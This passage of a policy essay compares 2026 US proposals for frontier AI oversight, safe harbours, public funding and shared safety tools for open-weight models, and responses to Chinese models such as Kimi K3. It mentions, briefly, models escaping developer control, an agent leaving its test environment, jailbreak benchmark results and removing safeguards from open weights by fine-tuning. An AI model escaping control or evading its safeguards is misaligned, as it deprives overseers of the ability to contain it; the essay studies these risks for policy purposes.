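OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, each published a plan in June, with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) coming eight days before Anthropic's. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Sexton (2026) asked for something stricter in August in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Senate negotiators had their own draft by September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington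 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond the company's June plan (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with private assessors in between | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | The developer can publish whatever the result |
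| Anthropic, June | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work | The government | Same rules as for closed models above the size limits |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | An order has to come before publication |
| Sexton, August | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Any model that fails stays unreleased | A failed model stays unpublished |
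| Senate draft, September | The developer shows that it took reasonable care | The government | Depends on what counts as reasonable |
| Amodei, November | Government agencies or firms they license | The government, which could also stop training | The government can act long before publication |

OpenAI's proposal has the weakest test. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The company would then publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that takes its title from OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with evaluations. Sexton puts CAISI's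 budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

Publishing the findings puts some pressure on the developer of a closed model, who can fix the service after customers complain. It has little effect on an open-weight model if the report and the weights come out on the same day. Requiring the developer to wait a month after the report before releasing the weights would give defenders and critics time to respond, without giving CAISI a veto.

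In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power "to block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that rise with a company's global revenue. In October, the press obtained a draft bill the company had been showing to lawmakers, which gave the government a much narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

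Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said the bill represented its June proposals but promised to revise it after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

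The word "imminent" would be a particular problem for open weights. Blocking a model would work only before its weights are published, and few open models would pose an imminent risk at that point. The danger usually comes months later, after somebody has fine-tuned the model and found a harmful use for it. A better test would be what a capable attacker could probably do with the weights over the next year or two.

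The FRONTIER Act has a related gap, because it doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough. As Sexton describes the act, a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. If the model's weights are open and the risk is found after release, the order would come too late to stop copies from circulating.

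Sexton would require that decision for every frontier model. Sexton responds to people who fear a government veto by arguing that the government already has one. In June officials used an export-control order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards, and they later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Written criteria would at least let a developer know what it had to show. Sexton also wants decisions to be time-limited and reversible. Publishing weights cannot be reversed, so that principle favours a temporary delay when the evidence is unclear.

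By November, Amodei wanted testing by government agencies or firms they license, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Under his proposal, the government could block the training of a model as well as its release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but prefers such judgements to letting companies decide alone. That preference seems right, though the first few decisions will look arbitrary to those they go against.

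Senate negotiators also discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Another Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, wants federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

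Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In 2025 they had proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that released a model without taking part.

A separate dispute is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. An early draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the states' rules on frontier safety. In its June plan, Anthropic accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and Amodei now wants federal rules to be mainly minimum standards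 that states can exceed.

Khan objects that Congress can preempt SB 53 in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests and standards for auditors. In the meantime, companies might have no working rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one was operating.

### How a safe harbour would work

Proposals for a safe harbour for AI developers differ in which legal claims they would protect against, and those differences determine who pays when something goes wrong.

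The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes offering AI companies conditional protection from antitrust law. The leading laboratories want to cooperate on security, including against companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, but Just Security reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at other companies. Companies that accepted the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American open models instead of relying on Chinese ones.

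This bargain is attractive because each side gets something it wants, but the schedule is risky. If a company lost its antitrust protection whenever a model failed the evaluation, the company would press the evaluators to pass the model. If it lost nothing, a company that didn't want to publish could submit a model it expected to fail. The agreement could address both problems by letting a company substitute an older or smaller model, or one trained without hazardous data.

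*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If companies are allowed to discuss delaying dangerous products, they can also discuss delaying inconvenient ones. The exemption would be safer if it listed the permitted subjects, such as attacks and test methods, and excluded prices, customers and launch dates. A government official could attend the companies' meetings and keep a record.

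An antitrust safe harbour would not stop a hospital from suing a developer whose model was used to attack it, but the case would be hard to win. The hospital would need to show which model the attacker used, and the developer would argue that the attacker was to blame. Victims and their insurers would probably continue to bear most of the loss from misuse of open weights.

A safe harbour law would list duties for developers, such as testing a model with hostile fine-tuning, getting an outside review and filtering the training data. A developer that performed them could not be sued for what third parties later did with the weights. Small developers would gain the most, since one lawsuit could ruin them.

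Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. Another month of testing would cost $3 million and halve the chance, saving $5 million on average. A company that had to pay for the harm would do the extra testing. A company with a safe harbour would save money by skipping it, unless the law required it. The legal list would become the most that anyone did, and officials would have to update it as fast as the attacks improved. If the harm then occurred, the victims would bear the full $500 million. (The numbers are invented.)

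Both leading developers reject blanket protection of this kind, at least in public. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect companies from liability.

There are options between full liability and none. A court could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it performed the listed duties, unless the victim proved otherwise. Or the industry could pay into a compensation fund. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which each buys insurance, all contribute after a major accident, and the law caps what they owe in return. A fund would help victims of attacks that used open weights, because they would only have to show that the attack used AI, not identify the developer responsible. Contributions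 could depend on a developer's size and the models it publishes, so that a university laboratory would pay almost nothing.

### Whether legal force helps or hurts

Supporters of a legal backstop argue that cooperation works better when companies cannot opt out. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. A law would also protect careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. The European Code partly supports the case for a backstop. Companies that had ignored the Seoul deadline without consequence had to take the Code seriously, because refusing to sign it did not free them from the Act.

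The main argument against such laws is that people stop talking openly to someone who can punish them. OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It might have reported this more vaguely if an official could have used the statement to block the release. Under Anthropic's October draft and the FRONTIER Act, evaluators must report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours, which would give a company a reason to show its evaluators less. Amodei's plan to give evaluators the same access as an employee would make it harder to withhold information from them.

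Redactions create a similar problem. Khan notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it, and decide what to withhold as a trade secret. The annual audit would not check whether the redactions were justified. Khan suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, which could then check the redactions without publishing instructions for attackers.

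Aviation has long combined strict rules with candour. American pilots need licences and can lose them, yet they send NASA many reports about their own mistakes. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI developers could have a similar channel for near misses, such as an agent that briefly left its test environment, while a separate office kept the power to block a release. Because developers are fewer than pilots and much easier to recognise from the details, removing names would not hide them, and the channel would have to rely mostly on the promise not to punish.

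The fear that companies will stop being candid is therefore a weak argument against having a law, but it is a reason to design the law carefully, and above all to keep testing and decision-making in separate offices. CAISI has earned companies' trust partly because it can't punish them, so Congress might do better to let CAISI test and leave the decisions to the commerce secretary.

Open developers have a different complaint. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that Anthropic's rules would not formally ban open models but would prohibit what makes them valuable. Khan shares CaseMark's worry about cost, calling the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier.

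The cost of testing is the easier part to fix, because a government that wants open models could pay for their evaluations. MacCarthy, however, argues in Tech Policy Press that developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they make the separate business decision to publish the weights. That principle is fair, but the same rules would affect open and closed models differently. A law requiring every company to monitor, patch and recall its models would in effect ban open release.

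Legislators could instead let open developers meet the same standard by other means. A developer that can't watch for misuse could do more hostile fine-tuning before release, filter its training data and give defenders longer to prepare. It could also sign agreements with the largest hosting companies to report serious abuse. For most models, this would cost less than running a monitored service for years. No amount of preparation would be enough for a few of the most dangerous models, and any standard worth having would require developers to keep those weights closed for a while.

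## Shared safety tools and public investment in open models

Hostile fine-tuning, data filtering and longer preparation all cost money, and a developer that gives its weights away cannot easily charge for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better safeguard for an open model would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $20,000 to each of the 2,000 organisations that run the model, or $40 million in total. No organisation will spend $10 million to gain $20,000, and each can hope to get the safeguard free if another pays. The seller of a closed model avoids this problem by adding the cost to its customers' bills.

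Many of the people who would benefit from shared safety tools do not use open models themselves. A hospital, for example, may lose its records to an attacker who uses an open model that the hospital has never downloaded. So even if the 2,000 organisations pooled their money, they would mostly buy protection for themselves, such as a filter that keeps a chatbot from embarrassing them. They have much less reason to pay to stop a stranger from growing a virus, so the money for that would have to come from governments and philanthropies.

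The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told the European Union in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that technical safeguards for open-weight models are underfunded. It said Europe's public AI funding goes largely to computing and model training, and comparatively little to helping society withstand misuse.

A small levy on companies that host open models may be a way to collect money from users for shared safety work. Nobody can charge for a download, but hosting companies already charge for running the models. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that free weights are useless without expensive computers to run them. They also mention lighthouses, which ship owners pay for through dues. The levy would miss anyone who runs a model on private machines.

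### Shared tools and tests

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that gives away software for finding and dealing with harmful content. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord backed its launch in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). The Manila Times (2025) reported that ROOST had more than $27 million in funding from philanthropies and technology companies for its first four years. A board of directors governs ROOST, and a committee of engineers from across the field guides its technical decisions.

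In ROOST's first year, Discord donated Osprey, which helps platforms investigate abuse, and ROOST acquired Coop, a system for human moderators, from the company Cove (François, 2025, *ROOST in Review*). Osprey now processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*.

The most useful of these tools for open models is probably gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks content against a written policy. A company that hosts K3.1 Pro could write a policy on hacking requests and check its customers' prompts without building a monitor from scratch. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that nobody can withdraw the tool. Irreversibility is the main argument against publishing a dangerous model, but here it is an advantage, because a small company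 can rely on the tool without worrying that OpenAI will discontinue it. Attackers can also download it and practise getting past it.

In 2026 ROOST also signed a partnership with the Quebec research institute Mila at a meeting of G7 ministers. Their first joint release checks a chatbot's answers for anything that encourages young people to kill themselves. *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, from ROOST, describes it as needing little enough computing power to run on an ordinary processor.

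These tools are optional. They make safety cheaper for a company that wants it, but someone who runs a model to attack a hospital will not install them. They also deal mainly with child safety and online abuse, not weapons. Even for child safety, François says, some of the most urgently needed tools are still unavailable.

MLCommons, an industry nonprofit, developed a safety test called AILuminate with support from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the development process as open. MLCommons uses more than 24,000 prompts per language, covering twelve kinds of hazard. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. A system's grade depends on how often it gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system.

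The results so far are not very reassuring. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports grades for 39 systems, first on ordinary prompts and then on prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. None earned the top grade of "Excellent" even on the ordinary prompts, and 35 got a lower grade under attack. The grades are also more generous than they sound, since "Good" covers systems that give unsafe answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of the prompts.

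A more basic limitation of AILuminate for open weights is that it only sends a model a single prompt and grades the answer. This measures refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away, but not what the model could do afterwards. MLCommons also withheld the names of the 39 systems because the jailbreak test was still a draft, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose between them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* reports that the developers of an early MLCommons test found problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and collected them to help later tests avoid them.

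### Public computing and public models

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives AI researchers access to computing and data. It began in January 2024 as a pilot with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and GovExec (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). The centre will also work with regional hubs. NSF wants these hubs to bring together research institutions, government, industry and philanthropy.

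The award comes to $7 million a year, which is far too little to build a frontier model, and the operations centre will mainly coordinate partners and train users. The centre will therefore probably contribute to safety by helping more people examine existing models. A university team with enough computing time can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish how long they lasted, a result the model's developer has little reason to release.

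Switzerland went further and paid for a fully open model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, estimates its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Taipei Times (2025), a nonprofit called the Public AI Inference Utility lets people use Apertus on the web.

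Publicly funded models rarely attract many users. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) blame bureaucracy and a lack of skill in turning research into products, though they credit the Swiss effort with some use in the public sector. Nonprofit models have the same difficulty. Tan, Vincent and colleagues report that in May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had about 6 million monthly downloads, while OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had about 29,000. They note that research funders sometimes pay to train a model but rarely to keep it running for users.

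A model with modest abilities and few users adds little risk but also protects few people. Its main value for safety is scientific. Because the Swiss team published its training data, researchers can remove a topic, retrain a small version of the model and test what knowledge is missing. They cannot do this with K3.1 Pro because only Moonshot has its training data.

### Three plans for joint development

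Some proposals call for far more spending, shared among countries because few could afford it alone. *Airbus for AI* takes its name from the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. It proposes that countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland combine their national laboratories and companies into a "Public AI Company". The members would train models jointly and sell access through one service, and each country would adapt the models to its own language and needs.

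Ten people could build the company's first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. A leading frontier model would cost around $2 billion, and the company plans to put that off until it has found customers.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a similar group of countries reach the frontier within a few years. Its authors include researchers at Oxford and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They project that the cost of a leading training run will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster will grow by a factor of 1.9 each year, from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable and that a laboratory may need several runs a year. Their estimate for 2026 was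 $1.15 billion per run, while Anthropic's chief executive had predicted $5–10 billion.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield expected a frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster to cost about ten times as much. The partnership would follow the example of the F-35 fighter jet, which allies help pay for and build under American leadership.

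| Plan | Cost estimate | Who decides | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus for AI | $150,000 for a first product; $2 billion for a frontier model | A consortium of national bodies | It would start from open models, with no firm rule for its own |
| Oxford blueprint | $6.6 billion per training run and $20.6 billion per cluster by 2028 | The founding countries | They would choose; the plan assumes licensing |
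| Belfield's partnership | Hundreds of billions of dollars in total | Mainly the US government | Members use an API, or licensed bodies get the weights under monitoring |

Plans for more expensive models are less open. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once models become dangerous enough. They argue for their proposed partnership on the grounds that a country relying on other people's open models would then fall behind. The partnership could publish its own weights, but they don't assume that it would.

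Belfield compares the licensed bodies to nuclear power stations, which receive fuel from a central plant under the supervision of inspectors. The inspectors of an AI partnership would check that nobody had copied the weights or fine-tuned the model for dangerous purposes. But copying weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the original in place, so the inspectors might never notice the theft.

The allied partnership would also get the best chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Belfield thinks this could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, which would relieve the pressure to cut corners but concentrate a great deal of power. Belfield rates the plan above private and purely national projects on safety and legitimacy, and below both on feasibility. The plan depends on a clear lead over everyone outside the partnership. With Chinese open-weight models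 now only months behind, the partnership would have less time for caution than Belfield hoped.

### Whether public money reduces risk

Public funding for training models does not reduce risk by itself. A publicly funded open model at the frontier would help defenders, but it would also give them less time to prepare before attackers have similar capabilities.

Supporters of public models often say these models would replace Chinese ones. This is a good argument about dependence. For example, a hospital that switches from K3.1 Pro to a European model with published training data has less reason to worry about hidden faults. But it is a poor argument about misuse, because attackers can keep using whichever model helps them most. The public model would have to be safer than the alternatives and no more useful to attackers, and typical training grants don't ensure either.

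A funder can attach safety conditions to its grants, as Hedlin proposes for American open models. Suppose a government gives a developer $50 million for an open model and requires tests with hostile fine-tuning and an outside review before publication. If these cost $1 million in total, they use 2% of the grant. The government has in effect paid for them, which addresses CaseMark's worry that small laboratories cannot afford testing. The funder should hold back the last payment until it has seen the results, because after publication it could reclaim the money but not the weights.

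A government that lends its own supercomputer has even more leverage, because it can stop the training run. It could also use its access to the machines to inspect the training data, which is where filtering for hazardous biology would be most effective.

*Airbus for AI* suggests another kind of condition for countries that run AI as a public utility. Regulators let water companies earn a fixed return on approved pipes, and they could treat computing clusters the same way. With an allowed return of 8%, for example, a $1 billion cluster would earn $80 million a year. The regulator could then refuse to approve the next cluster until the company had met certain terms. The plan mentions "open-weights releases or independent audits" as possible terms. A company that could choose between them might publish a dangerous model to avoid an audit, so an audit should always come first.

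Unconditional support is still reasonable for most research because it is quicker and leaves scientists free to follow their results. A small language model for Swiss schools, for example, does not need to be tested for whether it could help someone make bioweapons. Conditions matter when the planned model would be nearly as capable as the best open models already available. The agency that paid for a model should not also judge whether it is safe to release, since officials who have spent billions on a national project will be reluctant to find it too dangerous.

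### Procurement as a lever

Governments can also influence developers as customers. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants them to use some of it to support European open-weight developers. Under its proposal, buyers choosing between equally capable products would prefer the one with a published safety evaluation. The think tank opposes a general rule in favour of open models because it expects closed ones to remain better for many tasks. It estimates that Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is 6–12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models.

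The €2 trillion covers everything from roads to medicines, so AI is only a small part of it. A purchasing rule also can't influence a foreign developer that gives its weights away and doesn't want European contracts. It can do more to influence the companies that host open models. A ministry could require its host to check customers' identities and report serious abuse, and the host might well find it easier to do this for all its customers than for one.

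Buyers who are not specialists need test results they can understand, and MLCommons (2026) is planning a risk label that would summarise them. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm support the programme. If the label is based on AILuminate, it will show a hospital how the model treats ordinary users, which the hospital needs to know, but not how dangerous the weights are to everyone else. Governments should therefore ask for a separate test with the safeguards removed.

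The Centre for Future Generations also suggests that Europe's public computing centres favour applicants with open-source approaches. This would reward openness whether or not the model was safe. The centres could easily add the safety evaluation the think tank already wants from sellers.

### Who collects the subsidy

Critics often object that public money for open AI mostly ends up with the companies that sell chips and cloud computing. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026), in *European Public AI*, describe a market in which a few private companies outside Europe control everything from computing to finished products. They worry that Europe's spending could reinforce its dependence on these companies. Even the Oxford blueprint, which aims for independence, concedes that its computing power would in practice rely on American chips.

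Tan, Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that if governments paid to run open models, Meta and other companies that build on them would also benefit, because their products would become cheaper to operate. The AI Now Institute warns in *The Openness Imperative* (2024) that talk of openness can legitimize the further growth of large technology companies. Foreign companies may also buy local ones that received public support, as the American chip maker AMD did with the Finnish company Silo, which had earlier received help from public supercomputers.

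Vendors reply that they contribute too. Nvidia, which has joined NSF's regional hubs, says private companies can supply technology and expertise while public institutions direct them toward public needs. That is fair but incomplete, because students who learn on Nvidia's systems are also likely to become its customers. Nvidia also signed the July 2026 letter asking for shared public computing.

Any public computing programme has to buy chips from someone, so a vendor's profit is not a reason to reject it, but it is a reason to ask what the public gets that the market would not have supplied. More computing for models that companies would have built anyway gives the public little. Test design, data filtering and the upkeep of shared tools offer more, and much of their cost is salaries. They also cost much less than computing. The Oxford blueprint values Europe's commitments to AI computing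 at more than €20 billion, and 1% of that would be several times what ROOST raised for its first four years.

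## Developers in other countries

Conditions on grants and contracts bind only developers that want the money. Moonshot needed nothing from the US government when it published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and people in nearly every country could then download them. The protection that one country's arrangement gives its residents is therefore limited by the least careful developer anywhere that is capable of building frontier AI.

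An attacker looking for a model will choose the most dangerous one that anyone has published. Suppose developers in country *i* can build models with a dangerous ability of *c*ᵢ, and the rules there let them publish up to a limit of *l*ᵢ. The attacker then gets

available ability = the highest value, across all countries, of min(*c*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ)

Suppose American developers can build models with a capability of 100 but may publish only those up to 50. Chinese developers can reach 85 and developers in a third country can reach 60, and neither country limits what they publish. An attacker can then get a model at 85, even if the United States lowers its limit to 30. If China adopts a limit of 50, the best model the attacker can get is the third country's, at 60. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement between the two leading countries would help a good deal without a treaty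 that covers everyone, and why the benefit shrinks as other countries catch up.

### Kimi K3 and the American reaction

Moonshot launched K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as an online service on 16 July. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for website coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July.

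American officials first accused Moonshot of building the model by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have had any effect. It adds that companies can take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. That seems the right place for a complaint about distillation, because distillation may cost Anthropic a lot of money, but a model Moonshot had built entirely by itself would be just as useful to someone attacking a hospital.

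The officials' proposals went well beyond distillation. Besides making hosting companies liable for breaches, they considered declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, and requiring companies to disclose that they use them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the Commerce Department also considered using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered simply advising people against using Chinese models.

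The US testing framework did not help with K3 because it depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Moonshot could have ignored the framework even if it had covered open models.

### What one country can still control

**Hosting companies** are the most useful point of control for a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or about 15 AI chips with 192 gigabytes each. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would need eight. Most users will therefore rent access to K3 from a host, and a government can set rules for the hosts on its territory.

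Anyone can also rent chips and run K3 themselves. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, running a copy would cost $40 to $75 an hour, which an organised criminal group can easily afford. The chip rental company would not normally know which model its customer was running. Rules that cover only companies selling access to K3 would therefore miss the customers who matter most. Identity checks for anyone who rents a large group of chips would catch more of them, but only in countries that adopt the rule.

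The proposed liability for hosting companies would apply only to Chinese models. A cautious American host would probably drop them, and its customers would switch to an American open model or a host abroad. Requiring hosts to monitor any capable open model for abuse, whatever its origin, would do more to reduce misuse.

Governments can refuse to buy Chinese models such as K3, and they have good reason to do so for sensitive systems because they cannot check K3's training data for hidden faults. But a purchasing ban does not stop others from using K3 to attack those systems.

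Domestic users would mostly obey a general ban, but it might not survive a court challenge. Officials had in mind emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which do not cover "information or informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped the government from restricting TikTok. No court has decided whether it covers model weights. Free downloads also involve no payment that the government could block. Requiring companies to disclose which model their product runs on would be cheaper and easier to defend, and would let a customer such as a hospital decide whether to use the product.

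**Chips** are the only item here that affects what Chinese developers can build. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. A two-year gap is hard to reconcile with tests that put the best open models only months behind. Liang had a reason to stress to investors how much hardware DeepSeek needs, but the shortage is real, and without it the gap would probably be even smaller.

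Cheung and Wang argue that China's shortage of computing power is one reason Beijing likes open weights. If Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world help to improve them, and Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to run them well. So the chip controls slow Chinese developers down but also give China another reason to let them publish. Lawfare makes a related criticism of sanctions against companies that distil American models: the sanctions restrict what goes into a Chinese laboratory but don't change its incentives, while Chinese cities compete to offer rewards such as vouchers for computing time.

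### Export controls on models

Export controls can restrict access to a closed model. On 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The order ended foreign access within hours, but it also cut off every American customer.

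According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and advertised that any business, anywhere, could run it on its own hardware. The order made that advertisement more persuasive, but it did not cause the release, because Z.ai could not have built the model in a day.

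Nothing like the June order is possible for weights that are already public. American export law generally does not cover published information. The one attempt to control weights, a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Congress could remove the exception for published information, but that would come too late to control K3's weights.

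Export controls can still work before a model's weights are published. The United States could forbid an American developer from publishing a dangerous model, though some lawyers raise free-speech objections, and it could prosecute someone who stole a closed model's weights and sent them abroad. But only the Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from uploading K3. Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban imports and exports of AI models between the United States and China, which Just Security describes, would not have changed this, because the weights would have stayed on servers outside America.

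### Making market access depend on tests

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any capable model onto the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Foreign and domestic developers would face the same tests, and the government could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a problem. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already requires all developers, including American ones, to show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets strict content rules before offering it to the Chinese public.

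The best feature of this plan is that it treats developers equally, wherever they are based. A rule that applied only to Chinese models could make people suspect that safety is an excuse for protecting American companies, and it would not cover a dangerous open model from anywhere else.

The plan's benefit is less clear for a model like K3. A failed test after the weights are published would not stop attackers. The plan therefore reduces misuse only if the threat of losing American customers makes a developer test its next model before publishing the weights, and withhold them if it fails. How well this works depends on how much the developer wants those customers.

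There is some evidence that Chinese developers want American users. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API." Cheung and Wang quote Li as saying that an open release also makes a company famous, and that it can then earn money from its API and from partnerships. A developer with this strategy would lose something if American hosts had to drop its models. But it can also win customers in other countries, and a company that gives away its weights earns little from each American user.

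The plan also needs to cover developers that refuse to apply. American testers could examine a developer's published weights without its help, and an American hosting company that wanted to offer the model could pay for the testing. This would keep good Chinese models available to American businesses, but it would also remove most of the developer's reason to test early, because someone else would do it later.

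### How China handles open models

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, so the government's view of the risks matters more than any American rule. So far it has encouraged open release. Cheung and Wang give several reasons besides the shortage of chips. A ministry or bank that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. Open models also build goodwill abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries with AI.

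Some Chinese companies keep some or all of their models closed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who wanted revenue from the API.

China's compulsory screening deals mainly with content, and its 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not require a developer to show that its weights would be safe if a foreign hacker used them. Official guidance goes a little further. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A leading think tank with government ties also tested 15 Chinese open models for coding, looking at misuse among other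 risks.

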